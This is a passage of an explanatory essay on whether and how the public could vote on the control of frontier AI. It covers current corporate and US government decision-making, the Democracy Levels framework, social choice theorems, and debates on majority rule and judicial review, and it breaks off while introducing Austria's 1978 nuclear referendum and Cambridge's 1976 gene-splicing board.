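# Voting on how advanced AI is controlled, and the institutions that make a vote legitimate

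## Who decides how AI is controlled, and what a vote could change

The democratic control of AI concerns whether the public should decide how the most capable AI systems behave, when they reach users and how fast they advance, and by what procedure it could do so. These systems, called frontier models, are the most advanced general-purpose AI models of their time, such as those behind OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. They write software, solve long problems and act on computer networks with little supervision, and a decision about one of them can affect people who never chose to use it. Proposals for voting on AI range from polls of a company's users to a treaty under which states would cast the votes.

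### Who decides now

Companies make most of the decisions about how advanced AI is controlled. A developer writes the rules for its model, selects the training data, starts and stops training, and largely decides who may use the model. In April 2026, Anthropic withheld its most capable model from general release and offered it to about 50 vetted partners. In *The AI stack’s architecture is a constitution. It’s being written without us*, Stanger (2026) acknowledged that this may have been the responsible choice, but objected that a single firm made such a large decision alone, without public deliberation or having to answer to anyone.

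Governments limit these choices to different degrees. The United States has no comprehensive federal law on AI, according to Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026), though Colorado, California, New York, Texas and other states have passed laws covering some aspects of it. In China, the Cyberspace Administration reviews models before public release, as Stanger notes.

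The US government's role in AI model releases has grown during 2026, but outsiders cannot easily follow how. An executive order of 2 June set up a voluntary scheme under which developers give the government up to 30 days of early access to certain models. In July, two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that the administration was dictating which organisations could use the newest models, while a White House official denied that it approves companies' releases (ChinaTechNews, *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). The White House finalised the scheme's framework in August but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, called the result a de facto licensing system. Without the framework's text, it is hard to establish whether a company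 could refuse.

On 29 September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They agreed to monitor their models during training and use, have an internal team check that monitoring, bring in an external auditor, and have an independent committee of the board oversee all of this, as summarised in Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Signing was voluntary. The accord has no formal enforcement mechanism, and President Trump described it as "morally binding", according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). On 3 December the White House announced that the companies are to hire their auditors by the end of 2026 and have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers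 of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

Congress could replace these promises with law. Democrats won both chambers in the midterm elections of November 2026, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites an exit poll in which more than half of voters said that AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice of candidate. But by 4 December lawmakers had reached no clear consensus on the core of a bill, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). An election like this can make AI a higher political priority, but voters can't use it to say which rule for AI they want, because they pick one candidate for every issue at once.

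### What a vote could decide

In public debate, people often treat four separate decisions about "controlling AI" as one: how a model behaves, whether a developer may release it, how fast development proceeds, and where companies build data centres.

Rules of behaviour cover what a model will do when someone uses it, such as whether it gives medical advice or argues for a political candidate. Some developers write these rules in a document called an AI constitution. Developers also use preference training, in which people choose between a model's answers and the developer adjusts the model towards the kind they choose, usually by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Voters could decide the text of a rule, but the developer would still have to train the model to follow it. If the rule proved to be a mistake, the developer could amend it and train the model again.

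After releasing a model, a company can withdraw it if it runs only on the company's own servers, but not if people have already downloaded its files. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three proposals in Congress that would let the government block a dangerous model. One of them, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. All three would leave the judgement to a new regulator in the Commerce Department. Voters probably could not judge each model themselves, because the evidence is technical, becomes available shortly before the decision and may be too dangerous to publish. They could more plausibly vote on the standard that the regulator applies.

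OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026), an essay by chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman, proposes limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. Altman added on X that soon "society will have to decide" how much smarter than people AI may become, as quoted in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). The essay's two principles, however, are about standards the industry would share. A public decision on the pace of AI development would need an electorate, a precise question and an agency able to stop a company that ignored the answer. AP cites a September poll in which 64% of Americans said AI was developing "too fast", but the poll provides none of these.

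The draft SAFE AI Act, one of the three proposals, would let the federal centre that tests AI models limit how quickly a company's models gain capability. Hashim and colleagues note that most of the Act's measures would take effect only after 18 months. The centre has a budget of $10 million a year and no permanent leader, and it has stopped publishing its research, according to AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. Even if a national vote clearly favoured a slower pace, a very small office would at present have to carry out that decision, and it would not apply to developers abroad.

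Siting is the only one of the four decisions that Americans already vote on directly, through local measures on data centres. Landes (2026), in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, attributes the November 2026 results mainly to utility bills, noise and strain on infrastructure. A town that refuses a data centre makes a choice about land and costs, but the developer can build elsewhere, and the town's vote doesn't limit what models trained at the new site may do.

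### The terms of a vote

The same ballots can produce different outcomes under different rules. Suppose a country with ten million registered voters holds a referendum on whether to license new frontier models. Four million people vote, 2.2 million for licensing and 1.8 million against. Under majority rule, which requires more than half of the votes cast, licensing passes with 55%. A supermajority rule sets a higher threshold. If it were two-thirds, licensing would need about 2.67 million votes and would fail. A double majority rule requires a proposal to win two counts, such as most votes and most states in a federation. If the country had ten states and licensing won in only four, it would fail under this rule too.

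A quorum is the minimum turnout for a vote to count. With a quorum of half the registered voters, or five million, the referendum above would be void. A quorum can also let opponents block a measure by not voting. With a quorum of three million, licensing passes if both camps turn out, but if the 1.8 million opponents all stay at home, turnout drops to 2.2 million and the referendum is void.

A ballot initiative lets citizens put a proposed law or constitutional amendment to a vote by gathering enough signatures. A campaign might collect 100,000 signatures for a law on safety audits and force a vote at the next election. A citizens' assembly is a group of, say, 100 residents chosen by lottery to mirror the population in age, sex and region. They study a question over several weekends and then make recommendations, without a mass ballot.

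Counting rules alone do not make a vote legitimate. A decision or an authority is legitimate when it gives people, including those who lose, reason to accept it. A candidate who concedes a close but fair election is recognising its legitimacy. A tyranny of the majority occurs when a majority uses its votes to violate the rights or basic interests of a minority. For example, speakers of a country's main language might vote to make every public service available only through an AI system that works in that language, shutting everyone else out of health care and benefits. The usual safeguard is a constitutional structure, meaning the rights, courts, divided powers, thresholds and procedures that govern and limit votes. A court could strike down the language measure under a guarantee of equal treatment. People have long disagreed about whether such limits protect democracy or restrict it.

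### Input and control

A company can hold a vote and still keep full control. Democratic input means that a body gathers the public's views but remains free to ignore them, as when a developer surveys users about its chatbot's tone and then makes the decision itself. Under democratic control, the public has the power to set the question and bind those who carry out the answer. A law comes close to this if voters placed it on the ballot themselves and a court will enforce it against the developer.

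In *Can Democracy Survive Artificial General Intelligence?* (2024), Seth Lazar and Alex Pascal argue that consulting the public does not by itself lead to public control. Lazar is a philosopher at the Australian National University, and Pascal worked on domestic policy in the Biden White House. A company that invites input has already decided which questions the public may answer, so it controls the agenda however faithfully it treats the answers. Building artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as a system that can perform any human cognitive function at least as well as the median person, will involve many decisions. In many of these, such as the choice of training data, they expect the public interest to conflict with the return on investment. They argue that once investors have put in tens of billions of dollars, the money will determine the agenda whatever the company's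 legal form. A consultation on safeguards also leaves out the question they think comes first, whether the public wants anyone to build AGI at all.

The claim about money now looks too strong. NDTV Profit reported that OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September 2026 at what the company called a "real competitive cost", and Anthropic presumably gave up revenue when it withheld its model in April. But the claim about the agenda still holds, because each company decided when to hold back and on what terms.

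There is still a case for public input. In *Toward Representative AI Governance* (2026), Kris Rose, who earlier helped run public consultations at Meta, proposes that the public define values and priorities while experts work out the implementation. He argues that this would produce better policy and rebuild trust. The public would set part of the agenda, which is more than Lazar and Pascal saw being offered. The scheme would not by itself oblige experts to follow those priorities, and Rose suggests a "People's Constitutional AI Council" as a possible step from input towards oversight.

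### The Democracy Levels

*Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) ranks the steps between pure input and full control. Its Democracy Levels are modelled on the scale for self-driving cars, on which a human driver hands over more and more of the driving. Here a "unilateral authority" hands over power. This is an entity, such as a company or a regulator, that can decide within its field without anyone's approval. The level depends on which of five roles the authority has passed to a democratic process.

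| Level | What the democratic process does | What the authority keeps |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Nothing | Every decision |
| L1 | Informs the decision with recommendations | The choice of question and timing, and freedom to interpret the answer |
| L2 | Specifies a decision that takes effect by default | A power to amend or veto, under a procedure or criteria fixed beforehand |
| L3 | Makes a binding decision | The choice of when to ask and what to ask; no veto, unless the decision proves infeasible |
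| L4 | Starts automatically when a stated condition occurs, and binds | The design of the arrangement, including its triggers |
| L5 | Governs itself, deciding when and how democratic processes run, under checks and balances | Nothing within the domain concerned |

In 2023 Anthropic ran Collective Constitutional AI, in which a roughly representative group of Americans proposed and judged principles for a model. Anthropic removed duplicates, reworded the principles somewhat and trained a research model on them. Ovadya and colleagues class this, with some hesitation, as a move from L0 to L1. The exercise could have reached L2 if Anthropic had fixed in advance how it would edit the principles and on what grounds it could reject them, and L3 if it had made a binding commitment to adopt the outcome. The level depends on what the company has promised to do with the result, so the participants and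 their task could have stayed the same.

One organisation can also be at several levels at once. Meta's Oversight Board, which the company created to review its content decisions, makes binding rulings on individual posts, which Ovadya and colleagues place at L4. Its opinions on general policy are only advice, at L1, and Meta did not design the board to represent the public. The board's lack of power over policy mattered in January 2025, when, by Stanger's account, Mark Zuckerberg ended fact-checking and rewrote the platform's speech rules without consulting it. She concludes that a company which creates its own overseer also decides what the overseer may review, and for how long. This is a serious problem for any scheme that relies on companies choosing to move power up the levels.

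A higher level is not always an improvement. If the participants are uninformed or unrepresentative, or if an organised group can manipulate the process, a binding result can commit everyone to a bad decision. Ovadya and colleagues therefore set three requirements for moving up a level. The process must be good enough for the power it receives, the authority must be willing and able, technically and legally, to bind itself, and the public must know about the process and accept it. They do not prescribe which decisions should go to a democratic process, but they think the case is strongest where a decision harms or benefits outsiders, where they cannot reasonably opt out, and where the effects are large enough to justify the expense. The release of a dangerous model meets these conditions more clearly than the choice of a chatbot's tone, which a user can often change or avoid by switching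 to a rival.

On Lazar and Pascal's test, even L3 falls short of democratic control, because the authority still picks the question. Democratic control begins at L4, within limits the authority set, and is complete only at L5. The levels measure only how much power has moved. They don't specify how large a majority a proposal needs or what happens to people on the losing side.

Five questions apply to any vote on AI. The first is who may vote, since a company's users, a nation's citizens and a group picked by lottery can give different answers to the same proposal. The second is who sets the question, because control of the wording and the options can decide a result before voting starts. The third is what counts as winning, which alone determined whether the invented referendum on licensing passed or failed. The fourth is what makes the result binding, which may be a statute, a contract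 or only a promise. The fifth is what protects the losers, such as a right that a court will enforce, a veto or a chance to reopen the matter later.

The White House accord illustrates these questions, although it was not a vote. Only the president and the heads of six companies had a say. They also set the terms, and each company signed for itself. Trump says they are bound "morally". The accord gave no new protection to members of the public who wanted stricter rules, or none. They must rely on existing law, under which the Federal Trade Commission has opened an investigation into several AI companies.

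## Majority rule and the case for constitutional limits on it

Majority rule gives every vote the same weight. Suppose 1,000 adults in a town vote on whether its schools may use AI tutors, and 600 are in favour. If the 400 opponents could block the plan, each of their votes would count for more than a supporter's. Under majority rule the opponents lose, but they had as much say as anyone else, which gives them a reason to accept the result even if they think it is wrong. This argument rests on equal respect for voters, whether or not the majority is right.

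### Two theorems behind majority rule

In 1952 the mathematician Kenneth May made this argument precise for choices between two options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* gives his four conditions for a voting rule. Universal domain means the rule produces a result for every possible combination of votes. Anonymity means the result doesn't depend on who cast which vote. Neutrality means that if every voter switched sides, the result would switch too, so neither option starts with an advantage. Positive responsiveness means a voter who moves towards an option never harms its chances, and one such move breaks a tie in its favour. May proved that majority rule is the only rule that meets all four conditions.

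Giving the mayor two votes would break anonymity. Requiring two-thirds approval for AI tutors would break neutrality, because 400 opponents could defeat 600 supporters but 400 supporters could not defeat 600 opponents. If the town required two-thirds for either option and otherwise made no decision, it would restore neutrality but lose positive responsiveness, because one changed vote would no longer settle a 500–500 tie.

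A rule that breaks one of May's conditions can still be good. Criminal courts break neutrality on purpose when they presume a defendant innocent, because convicting an innocent person is worse than acquitting a guilty one. Anyone who wants a supermajority rule for AI needs a similar reason for treating one mistake as worse than the other.

May's theorem is about fairness, but people also want decisions to be correct. *Epistemic Democracy* (List and Goodin, 2001) places this distinction at the centre of debates about democracy. The best-known argument that majorities tend to be correct is the jury theorem, which Nicolas de Condorcet published in 1785. It assumes that a question has a right answer, that each voter is more likely than not to find it, and that voters' errors are independent. Under these assumptions, the majority is more likely to be right than any single voter, and its chance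 of being right approaches 100% as the number of voters grows.

Suppose 101 voters judge whether a new model could help a novice make a dangerous pathogen, and each independently has a 55% chance of being right. The majority is right if at least 51 voters are. The probability that exactly k voters are right is C(101, k) × 0.55^k × 0.45^(101−k), where C(101, k) is the number of ways to pick k people from 101. Adding these probabilities for k from 51 to 101 gives the majority about an 84% chance of being right. With 1,001 voters of the same ability, that chance rises above 99.9%.

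If each voter decides independently and has only a 45% chance of being right, the majority has a 16% chance of being right with 101 voters and less than a 0.1% chance with 1,001, so a large electorate will almost certainly choose wrongly.

On technical questions about AI, voters could easily be right less than 50% of the time. Most have never seen a model's test results, and they may think a system is safe when only specialists can detect the danger. Their judgments are also unlikely to be independent. If the 101 voters simply follow three commentators, each with about a third of the audience, the majority is right only when at least two of the commentators are. If each commentator is independently right 55% of the time, the majority is right about 57% of the time (0.55³ + 3 × 0.55² × 0.45), which is barely better than a single commentator.

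Shared evidence has a similar effect. If everyone relies on safety tests that the developer published, and there is a one-in-five chance that those tests mislead, adding voters cannot make the majority right more than about 80% of the time. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2016), in *Jury Theorems*, argue that competence and independence are hard to satisfy together. Voters' errors look independent only when we hold fixed what the voters share, such as the same news reports, but where those reports mislead, the voters are no longer more likely to be right than wrong.

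Any jury theorem also presupposes a correct answer, as Dietrich and Spiekermann note, and some questions about AI don't have one. Whether a model can help make a pathogen is a question of fact, but how much risk to accept for faster medical research is partly a question of values. For questions of the second kind, the argument from equal respect has to justify a vote by itself.

### Where a fair count goes wrong

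May's theorem applies to votes between two options, and AI policy choices usually involve more. Suppose a country can pause frontier development, license it or leave it alone, and its voters fall into three equal groups.

| Share of voters | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third | Pause | License | Leave alone |
| One third | License | Leave alone | Pause |
| One third | Leave alone | Pause | License |

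Each ranking is reasonable. The last group, for example, might dislike all regulation but prefer a temporary pause to a licensing system that permanently protects large companies. Yet two-thirds of voters prefer a pause to licensing, two-thirds prefer licensing to leaving AI alone, and two-thirds prefer leaving it alone to a pause, so whatever the country chooses, a majority would prefer something else.

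In a cycle like this, whoever sets the order of votes can choose the winner, because the option held back for the last round always wins. If parliament first compares a pause with licensing, the pause survives and then loses to leaving AI alone. If it first compares licensing with leaving AI alone, licensing survives and then loses to a pause. Other ways of counting have faults too. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no method of combining rankings of three or more options can meet five conditions that each seem reasonable.

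How often cycles occur is less clear. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they would be common in large electorates if every combination of rankings were equally likely, but even small departures from that assumption can make them much rarer. They cannot occur if all voters place the options on the same scale and prefer each option less the further it lies from their favourite. On a scale of strictness, licensing sits between leaving AI alone and a pause, so nobody with such preferences would rank it last, but the third group in the table does. Experiments in which people ranked options before and after discussing them are consistent with discussion bringing voters onto a shared scale, though the evidence is still limited.

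Even with two options, majority rule also ignores how much each voter stands to gain or lose. Suppose a town of 100 people votes on replacing the staff of its benefits office with an AI system. The change would save 51 residents $100 a year each. The other 49 claim benefits, and the system's errors would cost them $1,000 a year each. The proposal passes by 51 to 49, although the gains total $5,100 a year and the losses $49,000.

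Majority rule minimizes the number of people on the losing side, but it maximizes total benefit only if everyone has about the same at stake. Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey showed that when stakes differ, weighting each person's vote in proportion to their stake maximizes total benefit. In the town, this would give the opponents 490 votes and the supporters 51. But ballots don't show how much each voter has at stake, and voters would have reason to exaggerate their losses if larger losses earned them more votes. Unequal weights would also violate anonymity, and so give up the equality that made majority rule attractive.

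A majority can also vote to end voting. Suppose 52% of a country's voters approve a plan to hand all decisions about AI to a permanent council, with no further votes on the subject. A year later, three in every hundred voters have switched from supporting the council to opposing it, so 51% now oppose it but have no way to vote it out. Majority rule is meant to treat voters as equals, but here it has let the first majority deny all later ones the power it used itself.

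### The argument for constitutional structure

James Madison made the classic argument for limits in *The Federalist No. 10* (1787), which defended the proposed constitution of the United States. He defined a faction as a group of citizens, whether a majority or a minority, whose shared passion or interest runs against other people's rights or the lasting interests of the community. A government could remove the causes of faction only by abolishing liberty or by giving everyone the same opinions. Madison rejected both, so he looked for ways to control the effects of faction.

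Voters can outvote a minority faction but not a majority. Madison relied on elected representatives and a large republic to guard against oppression by a majority. A large republic has so many competing interests that people with a motive to oppress others will find it harder to form a majority and act together. This part of his argument is weaker now, since a national campaign can gather supporters online in days.

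Madison's other protection, which does not depend on distance, was to divide power between the states and the national government and then among separate branches. In *The Federalist No. 51* (1788), he proposed giving the officials in each branch the means and the motive to resist the others. A majority that captured one institution would still have to win over the rest.

The French writer Alexis de Tocqueville, who toured the United States in the early 1830s, thought these barriers might not be enough. In *Democracy in America* (1835) he asked where a person wronged by the majority could turn when the majority forms public opinion, elects the legislature and sits on the juries. He feared the majority's effect on thought as much as on law, because people who expect everyone around them to disapprove may stop voicing an opinion even when it is legal. He saw some protection in local self-government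 and in the habits of lawyers and judges.

John Stuart Mill developed this concern in *On Liberty* (1859), arguing that society may use force against an adult only to prevent harm to others. This principle puts a large part of life beyond the reach of any vote. Applied to AI, it would let a majority restrict a model that helps people build weapons, but not ban a chatbot because most people find its users foolish. People disagree about what counts as harm, however, so the principle does not settle every case. In *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), Mill also proposed extra votes for the educated, which violates May's anonymity condition and shows how easily fear of majorities can become an argument for rule by the few. Yet Mill also complained that Tocqueville's talk of majority tyranny would give conservatives a slogan against progressive laws, as Waldron (2006) recalls in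 *The Core of the Case Against Judicial Review*.

Madison, Tocqueville and Mill all treat limits on majority rule as a protection against democracy's dangers. The American legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued that many of these limits are part of democracy itself. His *Equality, Democracy, and Constitution* (1990) distinguishes two meanings of rule by the people. On the statistical view, the people's decision is whatever most individuals vote for. On the communal view, the people act together as members of one group, as musicians do in an orchestra, and share responsibility for the result. A person can share that responsibility only if the group treats them as a member.

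Dworkin derived three requirements from this. Everyone must have a part in decisions, which calls for votes and free speech. Everyone must have a stake, so decisions have to reflect equal concern for each member's interests. Everyone must keep their independence, so the community may not use coercion or hidden influence to shape what its members believe. Under the last requirement, a majority could not order chatbots to quietly steer users towards its religion, however large its margin. Dworkin accepted that a democracy may make unjust decisions, so long as its arrangements reflect some honest interpretation of equal concern. But he would not call it a democracy if a majority took everything for itself and ignored a minority's fate.

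The same argument applies to a vote to end voting. A majority gets its power from rules on who may vote and when elections take place. Dworkin argued that protecting these rules from a simple majority strengthens democracy, because it stops today's winners from preventing a different majority from forming later. Rights that limit what a law may do are harder to defend in this way. John Hart Ely, a constitutional scholar whose work Dworkin discusses, accepted the argument for free speech, which voters need to make their choice, but not for every personal liberty. Dworkin's wider claim depends on the communal view, and someone who holds the statistical view need not accept it.

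### What each limit does

A right prevents a majority from choosing certain outcomes. A right to equal treatment might stop the town above from adopting a benefits system that fails mainly disabled residents. It would probably not help the 49 if their larger losses were the only thing they had in common.

Courts enforce rights by issuing orders. If a resident sues, a judge can order the town to restore human staff. But someone must have the money and evidence to bring a case, and cases usually begin after the harm has occurred.

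Dividing power gives several bodies a part in one decision. A legislature might write the licensing standard, a regulator might apply it to each model, and a court might check that the regulator followed the law. Voters who want to punish an unpopular company would then have to control more than one institution. This also slows down a majority that has a good reason to act.

Federalism lets regional majorities make different choices, so that a mistake affects fewer people and others can learn from it. This works for AI in schools or police departments, where the effects stay mostly local, but it works badly for a model that anyone can download, because once the most permissive state allows its release, people in every other state can get it too.

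A supermajority rule protects any minority large enough to block a proposal, whether or not that minority has a good case. Under a two-thirds rule, the 49 benefit claimants could block the AI system, but so could 49 people who simply owned shares in a competing product. A minority of 10 would get no protection, which is why countries generally don't rely on thresholds alone to protect small groups.

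A constitution might limit majority rule with a delay, requiring two votes a year apart so that a measure passed in panic after an accident has to pass again after calmer debate. Unlike a high threshold, a delay lets a steady majority of 51% get its way eventually. But it is little help when the event voters want to prevent will happen within the year.

### How high a threshold should be

In *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock treated the choice of a voting threshold as a trade-off between two costs. One, which they called the external cost, is the cost a decision imposes on people who did not agree to it. *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, a chapter of the book republished by Econlib, explains that a person's expected external cost falls as the number of people who must agree rises. It reaches zero at unanimity, because anyone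 who expects to lose can refuse.

The other is the cost of reaching agreement, which rises with the number of people who must consent to a proposal. The last few holdouts can demand a lot in return for their votes. Buchanan and Tullock observe in another chapter, *The Costs of Decision-Making*, that dictatorship is the most efficient rule if this is the only cost considered. A company that decides by itself when to release a model has almost no such cost, and outsiders bear any external cost of its decision.

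The best threshold has the lowest total. The invented figures below are for a group of 100 people choosing one rule for minor decisions, such as the tone of a public chatbot, and another for decisions that could greatly harm some members.

| Votes required | Cost of agreement | External cost, minor decision | Total | External cost, grave decision | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51 | 5 | 20 | 25 | 200 | 205 |
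| 67 | 15 | 12 | 27 | 110 | 125 |
| 80 | 30 | 7 | 37 | 60 | 90 |
| 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |

For the minor decision, a simple majority has the lowest total, 25. For the grave one, the lowest total is 90, which comes from requiring 80 votes. This method gives no general reason to prefer a threshold of 51. A community could reasonably require more votes for decisions that might do more harm to those who oppose them.

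Requiring more than two-thirds of the vote to replace one option with another also prevents cycles among three options. In such a cycle, each voter can agree with at most two of the three winning comparisons, so average support for them cannot exceed two-thirds. In the example of pausing, licensing or leaving AI alone, however, no option would then beat any other, and the country would keep its existing policy.

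Buchanan and Tullock illustrate the trade-off in *The Rule of Unanimity* with oil drillers who impose costs on one another. A driller with more modern equipment than most may want collective limits on drilling, but if a simple majority sets the quotas, those with older equipment could vote him a small one. Only a unanimity requirement would remove that fear. AI companies that want common limits on a dangerous race would face the same problem, since trailing companies could use the limits to hold back the leader.

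The example also shows a gap in the theory. Unanimity protects the owner from the quota, but if he refuses every limit, the others have no protection from his drilling. A unanimity rule reduces external costs to zero only when doing nothing harms nobody. If 99 people want to stop one developer from running an unsafe system, giving that developer a veto leaves the 99 facing the full risk. A complete table would need another column for harms that continue because a proposal failed, which grow as the voting threshold rises.

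Timing also matters in choosing a voting rule. Buchanan and Tullock thought people could agree unanimously on a rule even where they would never agree on policies, because no one knows in advance which votes they will win. That is plausible for a rule meant to last generations and cover many subjects. A rule written only for AI would be harder to agree on, because chip makers, developers and people whose jobs are at risk already have a good idea which side they will be on.

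### Waldron's objection

The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron accepts that majorities can violate rights, but denies that this justifies giving judges the last word. He argues against strong judicial review, in which courts can strike down or refuse to apply a law passed by an elected legislature because they think it violates rights.

His argument begins with the fact that people who take rights seriously still disagree about what those rights require. One citizen thinks that a ban on AI-generated political messages protects fair elections, and another thinks that it violates free speech. A bill of rights can't settle the dispute, because they disagree about what its words mean. Someone has to decide, and appealing to "rights" can't show that a court should be the one to do it.

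Waldron then points out that judges also decide by majority. On the US Supreme Court, five votes defeat four, whatever the quality of the reasons on either side. Citizens, and the legislators who represent them, can defend majority voting as a way of treating people as equals. Judges represent nobody and have no comparable claim to an equal share of power. They could instead use Condorcet's jury theorem to argue that a majority of judges is likely to be right. But the theorem favours larger groups, so the same argument would support a legislature with hundreds of members.

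One familiar defence of constitutional limits compares them to the ropes that tied Ulysses to the mast. A society binds itself while calm so that it won't violate rights in a moment of madness. Waldron replies that the comparison fails when people have honestly changed their minds, or never agreed on what a right meant. In such cases judges choose one disputed view and hold everyone to it.

He also doesn't accept the argument that voters can always amend the constitution if they dislike a ruling. Amendments usually require a supermajority, so a court can change the law by five votes to four, while citizens need a much larger share to change it back. He asks why the people who disagree with the judges should carry the heavier burden. In May's terms, the arrangement isn't neutral because it favours the status quo the court has created.

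Waldron also thinks that people use "tyranny of the majority" too loosely. He distinguishes the minority who lose a vote from the minority whose rights the vote concerns. A philosopher with a secure job who votes against the AI benefits system and loses has suffered no tyranny. The danger arises when the two minorities are the same people, as when white legislators vote for white privilege and black legislators lose. Waldron notes that men and women are found on both sides of the abortion debate, as are black and white people on both sides of the debate over affirmative action.

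The historical record gives Waldron some support. In the 1960s the British Parliament liberalised abortion law, legalised consensual gay sex and ended capital punishment for murder, all without a court order. American courts struck down about 170 labour laws between 1880 and 1935. These cases show that legislatures can protect unpopular minorities and that courts can obstruct reform. They don't establish which does better on average, and Waldron describes the evidence on outcomes as inconclusive.

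His conclusion applies only to societies with working democratic institutions and courts, where most people care about rights and disagree about them in good faith. He accepts that the argument fails when a legislature is badly unrepresentative or when prejudice isolates a group so completely that it cannot find allies.

### Answers to the objection

Fallon (2008), in *The Core of an Uneasy Case for Judicial Review*, accepts for the sake of argument that courts are no better than legislatures at defining rights. He still defends judicial review, arguing that if violating a right is worse than protecting it too generously, it makes sense to give both courts and legislatures a veto over laws that might violate rights. The presumption of innocence rests on the same reasoning.

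An extra veto is useful when only one side has an important right at stake, but less so when both do. A developer might challenge a licensing law as a restriction on speech, while the people the law protects claim a right to safety. If a court strikes the law down, it protects the developer's claim but leaves the others without a remedy, because the court cannot pass a new law to protect them.

Dworkin answers that a court improves democracy when it correctly protects the conditions that make majority decisions legitimate, and damages it when it gets them wrong. Waldron objects that people care about who decides as well as what they decide. Nobody would excuse a procedure that excluded women just because it produced a good ruling on equality. Hutchinson, a law professor at Osgoode Hall in Toronto, goes further and doubts that we can reliably identify correct answers about rights at all. If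 we can't, an argument from better outcomes really depends on a view about the proper procedure.

The case for constitutional limits is strongest when they protect the vote itself. Waldron wants citizens to settle disagreements as equals, and they cannot do so if a majority abolishes elections or silences its opponents. He argues against giving judges the last word on every disputed right, but it does not follow that a bare majority should be able to take such steps.

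Isolated minorities are a harder case for both sides. Waldron accepts that judges may protect such groups when ordinary voters will not, since judges don't face re-election. But he says this works only if judges are less prejudiced than the public, and that a court can do little for a minority that has no support elsewhere. American courts ruled against segregation in the 1950s, but Congress had to pass the Civil Rights Act to make the change effective.

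Waldron defends decisions by elected legislatures, which debate a proposal and answer to voters afterwards. A company that polls its users about AI does neither, so his argument gives the poll's result no special authority. His objection to courts overruling legislatures also does not cover courts making officials obey the law. For example, it would not apply if a judge overturned a regulator's decision to license a model in breach of a standard set by the legislature.

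### When neither choice can be undone

Suppose a company wants to publish the files of a model that may help people design pathogens. No later vote can reverse publication, but if voters hold the model back, they can still allow its release next year. Dworkin's reason for stopping a majority from entrenching itself therefore seems to apply to a vote for release, because that vote would take the decision away from future voters. A two-thirds requirement for release would favour the status quo, as Waldron complains, but here only the status quo leaves the choice open.

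How cautious the rule should be depends on how much harm each mistake would do. If releasing a dangerous model would do nine times as much harm as delaying a safe one, it makes sense to hold a model back whenever the chance that it is dangerous exceeds 10%. At exactly 10%, the expected harms are equal, since 0.1 × 9 = 0.9 × 1. However, people will disagree about the ratio, and setting a threshold writes one answer into the rules before anyone has voted.

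Now suppose that the same model would speed up the search for a treatment, and that patients will die while the country waits. Delay is irreversible for them. It may be irreversible for everyone else too, if a less careful developer will soon publish a similar model and it will then be too late to set a common standard. Every option now rules out some later choice, so voters can no longer rely on caution to decide which choices to protect.

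When a vote requires a supermajority, the default, or what happens if the vote fails, matters as much as the threshold. Suppose 60% of voters want to keep an AI model private and 40% want it released. If release requires a two-thirds vote, the model stays private. If the law allows release unless two-thirds vote to stop it, the company can release the model even though most voters are opposed. The threshold and the votes are the same in both cases, so whoever set the default decided the outcome.

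Waldron's objection is strongest here, where both mistakes are final and about equally bad. There is no good reason to give either option an advantage, so a simple majority has the best claim to decide. Rights offer limited guidance, because patients and potential victims of an attack can both appeal to a right to life. A court would have to choose between them with no better answer than the voters have. The majority may still be badly wrong about the facts, but requiring a larger majority would not make anyone better informed.

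Some parts of a constitutional structure are still useful. Voters need access to the evidence and the freedom to criticise it. A court enforcing a limit has to act before publication. A legislature can reduce the advantage of the status quo by making a hold temporary. It might let a simple majority stop a release for six months while outside experts test the model, with the hold ending after that unless a new vote renews it.

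A legislature would do better to write such a rule before a particular model is at issue, when fewer people know which side they will be on. The legislature would still have to specify what happens if the evidence is no clearer after six months. The hold would not bind developers abroad, and lifting it would come too late for any patient who died in the meantime.

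## Austria's nuclear vote of 1978 and Cambridge's citizen board on gene splicing

In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, stopped some gene-splicing research for three months and asked a board of nine residents to judge whether the work was safe. Two years later Austria held a national referendum on whether to start its first nuclear power plant. In both places experts disagreed about the danger, so officials turned to people without specialist training. The Cambridge board could attach conditions to its answer, which Austria's yes-or-no vote did not allow.

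### The vote on Zwentendorf

Work on the nuclear plant began in April 1972 at Zwentendorf, on the Danube about 30 kilometres upstream from Vienna. Parliament had backed the project unanimously. The plant cost about 5.2 billion schillings, or roughly €1.4 billion adjusted for inflation. Its planners expected it to supply about a tenth of Austria's electricity.

In 1976 the government began a campaign to persuade the public that nuclear power was safe and useful. The campaign provoked a public dispute instead, and large demonstrations against the plant followed in 1977. An Österreichische Mediathek study of Austrian radio found that reports in 1976 focused on the power shortages expected if the plant stayed shut. Within a year they were covering a heated national argument, especially over nuclear waste.

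Opposition was strong in two regions, according to the conservation group Naturschutzbund. Residents of the Waldviertel, in the north, objected to plans to store nuclear waste there. In Vorarlberg, in the far west, people were also campaigning against a Swiss nuclear plant near the border. As calls for a referendum grew, the government agreed to hold one, expecting a clear Yes.

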